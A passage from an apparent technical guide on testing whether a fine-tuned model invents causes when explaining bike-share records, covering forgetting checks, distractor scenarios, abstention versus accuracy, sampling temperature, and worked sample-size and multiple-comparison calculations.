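The operator should also check whether training damaged what the model already knew. They can use Kaplan and colleagues' method to find facts that the starting model reliably knows, then ask all four students about them. Facts about streets, districts and companies with names like those in the explanations make the most sensitive test, because similar names cause the most forgetting. If the answers-only student forgets as much as the raw one, the explanations probably didn't cause the forgetting.

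Another set of tests should differ from the training data. The operator could use records from another city with different field names, or daily loans at a library, again in pairs with and without the cause. If the student attributes a fall in library loans to rain when the records contain no weather data, its habit of inventing causes extends beyond bike data.

Test records should also contain plausible distractions, such as the launch of a new app. Thakur and colleagues began each question with a short scenario about related parts of the game. Removing the scenarios raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%, with increases for all ten models tested. A test without such distractions would therefore make the student look more careful than it is.

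### Why answer accuracy is not enough

A student can answer correctly and still add unnecessary details. Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned an old Llama 2 model on questions about a software library. GPT-4 judged 43.9% of its test answers correct and another 37.8% correct but with unnecessary details. Measuring only accuracy would have combined these into about 82%. The extra details may or may not have been invented, so the operator still needs to check each claim against the record.

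Accuracy can also rise while abstention gets worse. When Thakur and colleagues let models search for more documents, mean accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.3%, but correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%.

If the student reasons before it explains, the operator should score the final explanation separately. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often identified early that a question lacked a premise but did not readily commit to that judgement. They also wrote two to four times as much text as for well-defined questions.

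The sampling setting can also affect the result, because always choosing the most likely token can completely hide a habit that appears in 12% of sampled answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. In one of his examples, the probability of a right answer is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across true-or-false questions, and the same model's expected score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at temperature zero. The operator should test at the setting users will get, and repeat the test at a second setting if users can change it.

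### How many test records

Suppose the operator wants to detect a fall in the share of explanations with an invented detail from $p_1 = 12\%$ to $p_2 = 6\%$. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If each student explains a different set of independent records, the number needed per student is

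$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $\bar p = 9\%$ is the average of the two rates, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ sets the 5% level and $z_\beta = 0.84$ sets the power. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.405 + 0.84 \times 0.402)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 356$$

Giving both students the same records usually lowers this number, because some records tempt both of them to invent. Asking for several explanations of each record also helps. Miller's formula covers both changes:

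$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\, \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The term $\omega^2$ measures variation between records. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each student's result varies when it explains the same record again, and $K$ is the number of explanations per record.

Suppose, as before, that a fifth of the records show no cause. The raw student invents a detail in 50% of those and 2.5% of the rest, and a better student halves both rates. Then $\sigma_A^2 = 0.0695$ and $\sigma_B^2 = 0.0474$. The value of $\omega^2$ is 0.0451 if the students are tested on different records and 0.0090 if they are tested on the same ones.

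| Design | Records per student | Explanations per student |
|---|---|---|
| Different records, one explanation each | 354 | 354 |
| Same records, one explanation each | 275 | 275 |
| Different records, ten explanations each | 124 | 1,240 |
| Same records, ten explanations each | 46 | 460 |

(Miller's formula gives 354 rather than 356 because it uses a slightly different approximation.) The last row is risky because a sample of 46 would include only about nine records without a cause. Ten explanations of the same record are not independent, and neither are the two versions of a paired record, so the standard error should account for this grouping. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that doing so tripled the standard error.

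Four students allow six comparisons, which increases the chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by six raises the requirement from 356 records to about 550. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes free software for such tests, reports a ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an analysis of variance that tests for any difference among all the models at once. A simpler choice is to name one main comparison, filtered against random subset, before seeing any results.

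The figure of 356 also holds only if every label is correct. With GPT-6 Sol's error rates from the earlier detection test, the judge would flag about 36.6% of one student's explanations and 32.7% of the other's. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 2,300 records per student.

Testing only records without a cause requires much less labeling. If the students invent details in 50% and 25% of those records, the first formula gives 58 records per student, or 232 explanations for all four students, few enough for two people to label by hand.
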